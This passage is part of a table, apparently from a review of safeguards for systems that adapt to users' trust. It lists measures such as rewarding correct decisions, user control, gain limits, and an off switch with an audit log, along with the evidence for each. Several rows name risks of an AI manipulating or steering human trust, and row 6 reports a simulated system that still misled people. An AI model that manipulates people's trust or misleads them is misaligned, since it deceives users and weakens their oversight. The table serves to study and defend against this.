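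| 6 | Rewarding correct decisions instead of trust | A program that pursues trust for its own sake | Did better than a trust reward in simulation, but still misled people | Neither |
| 7 | User control of adaptation | A machine that steers trust through its timing | Small or indirect comparisons, none with advice | EEG |
| 8 | Limits on gain, and waiting times between changes | Overshooting and runaway loops | Mostly mathematics | Neither |
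| 9 | Off switch and audit log | Adaptation that users cannot escape or inspect | No direct test | Neither |
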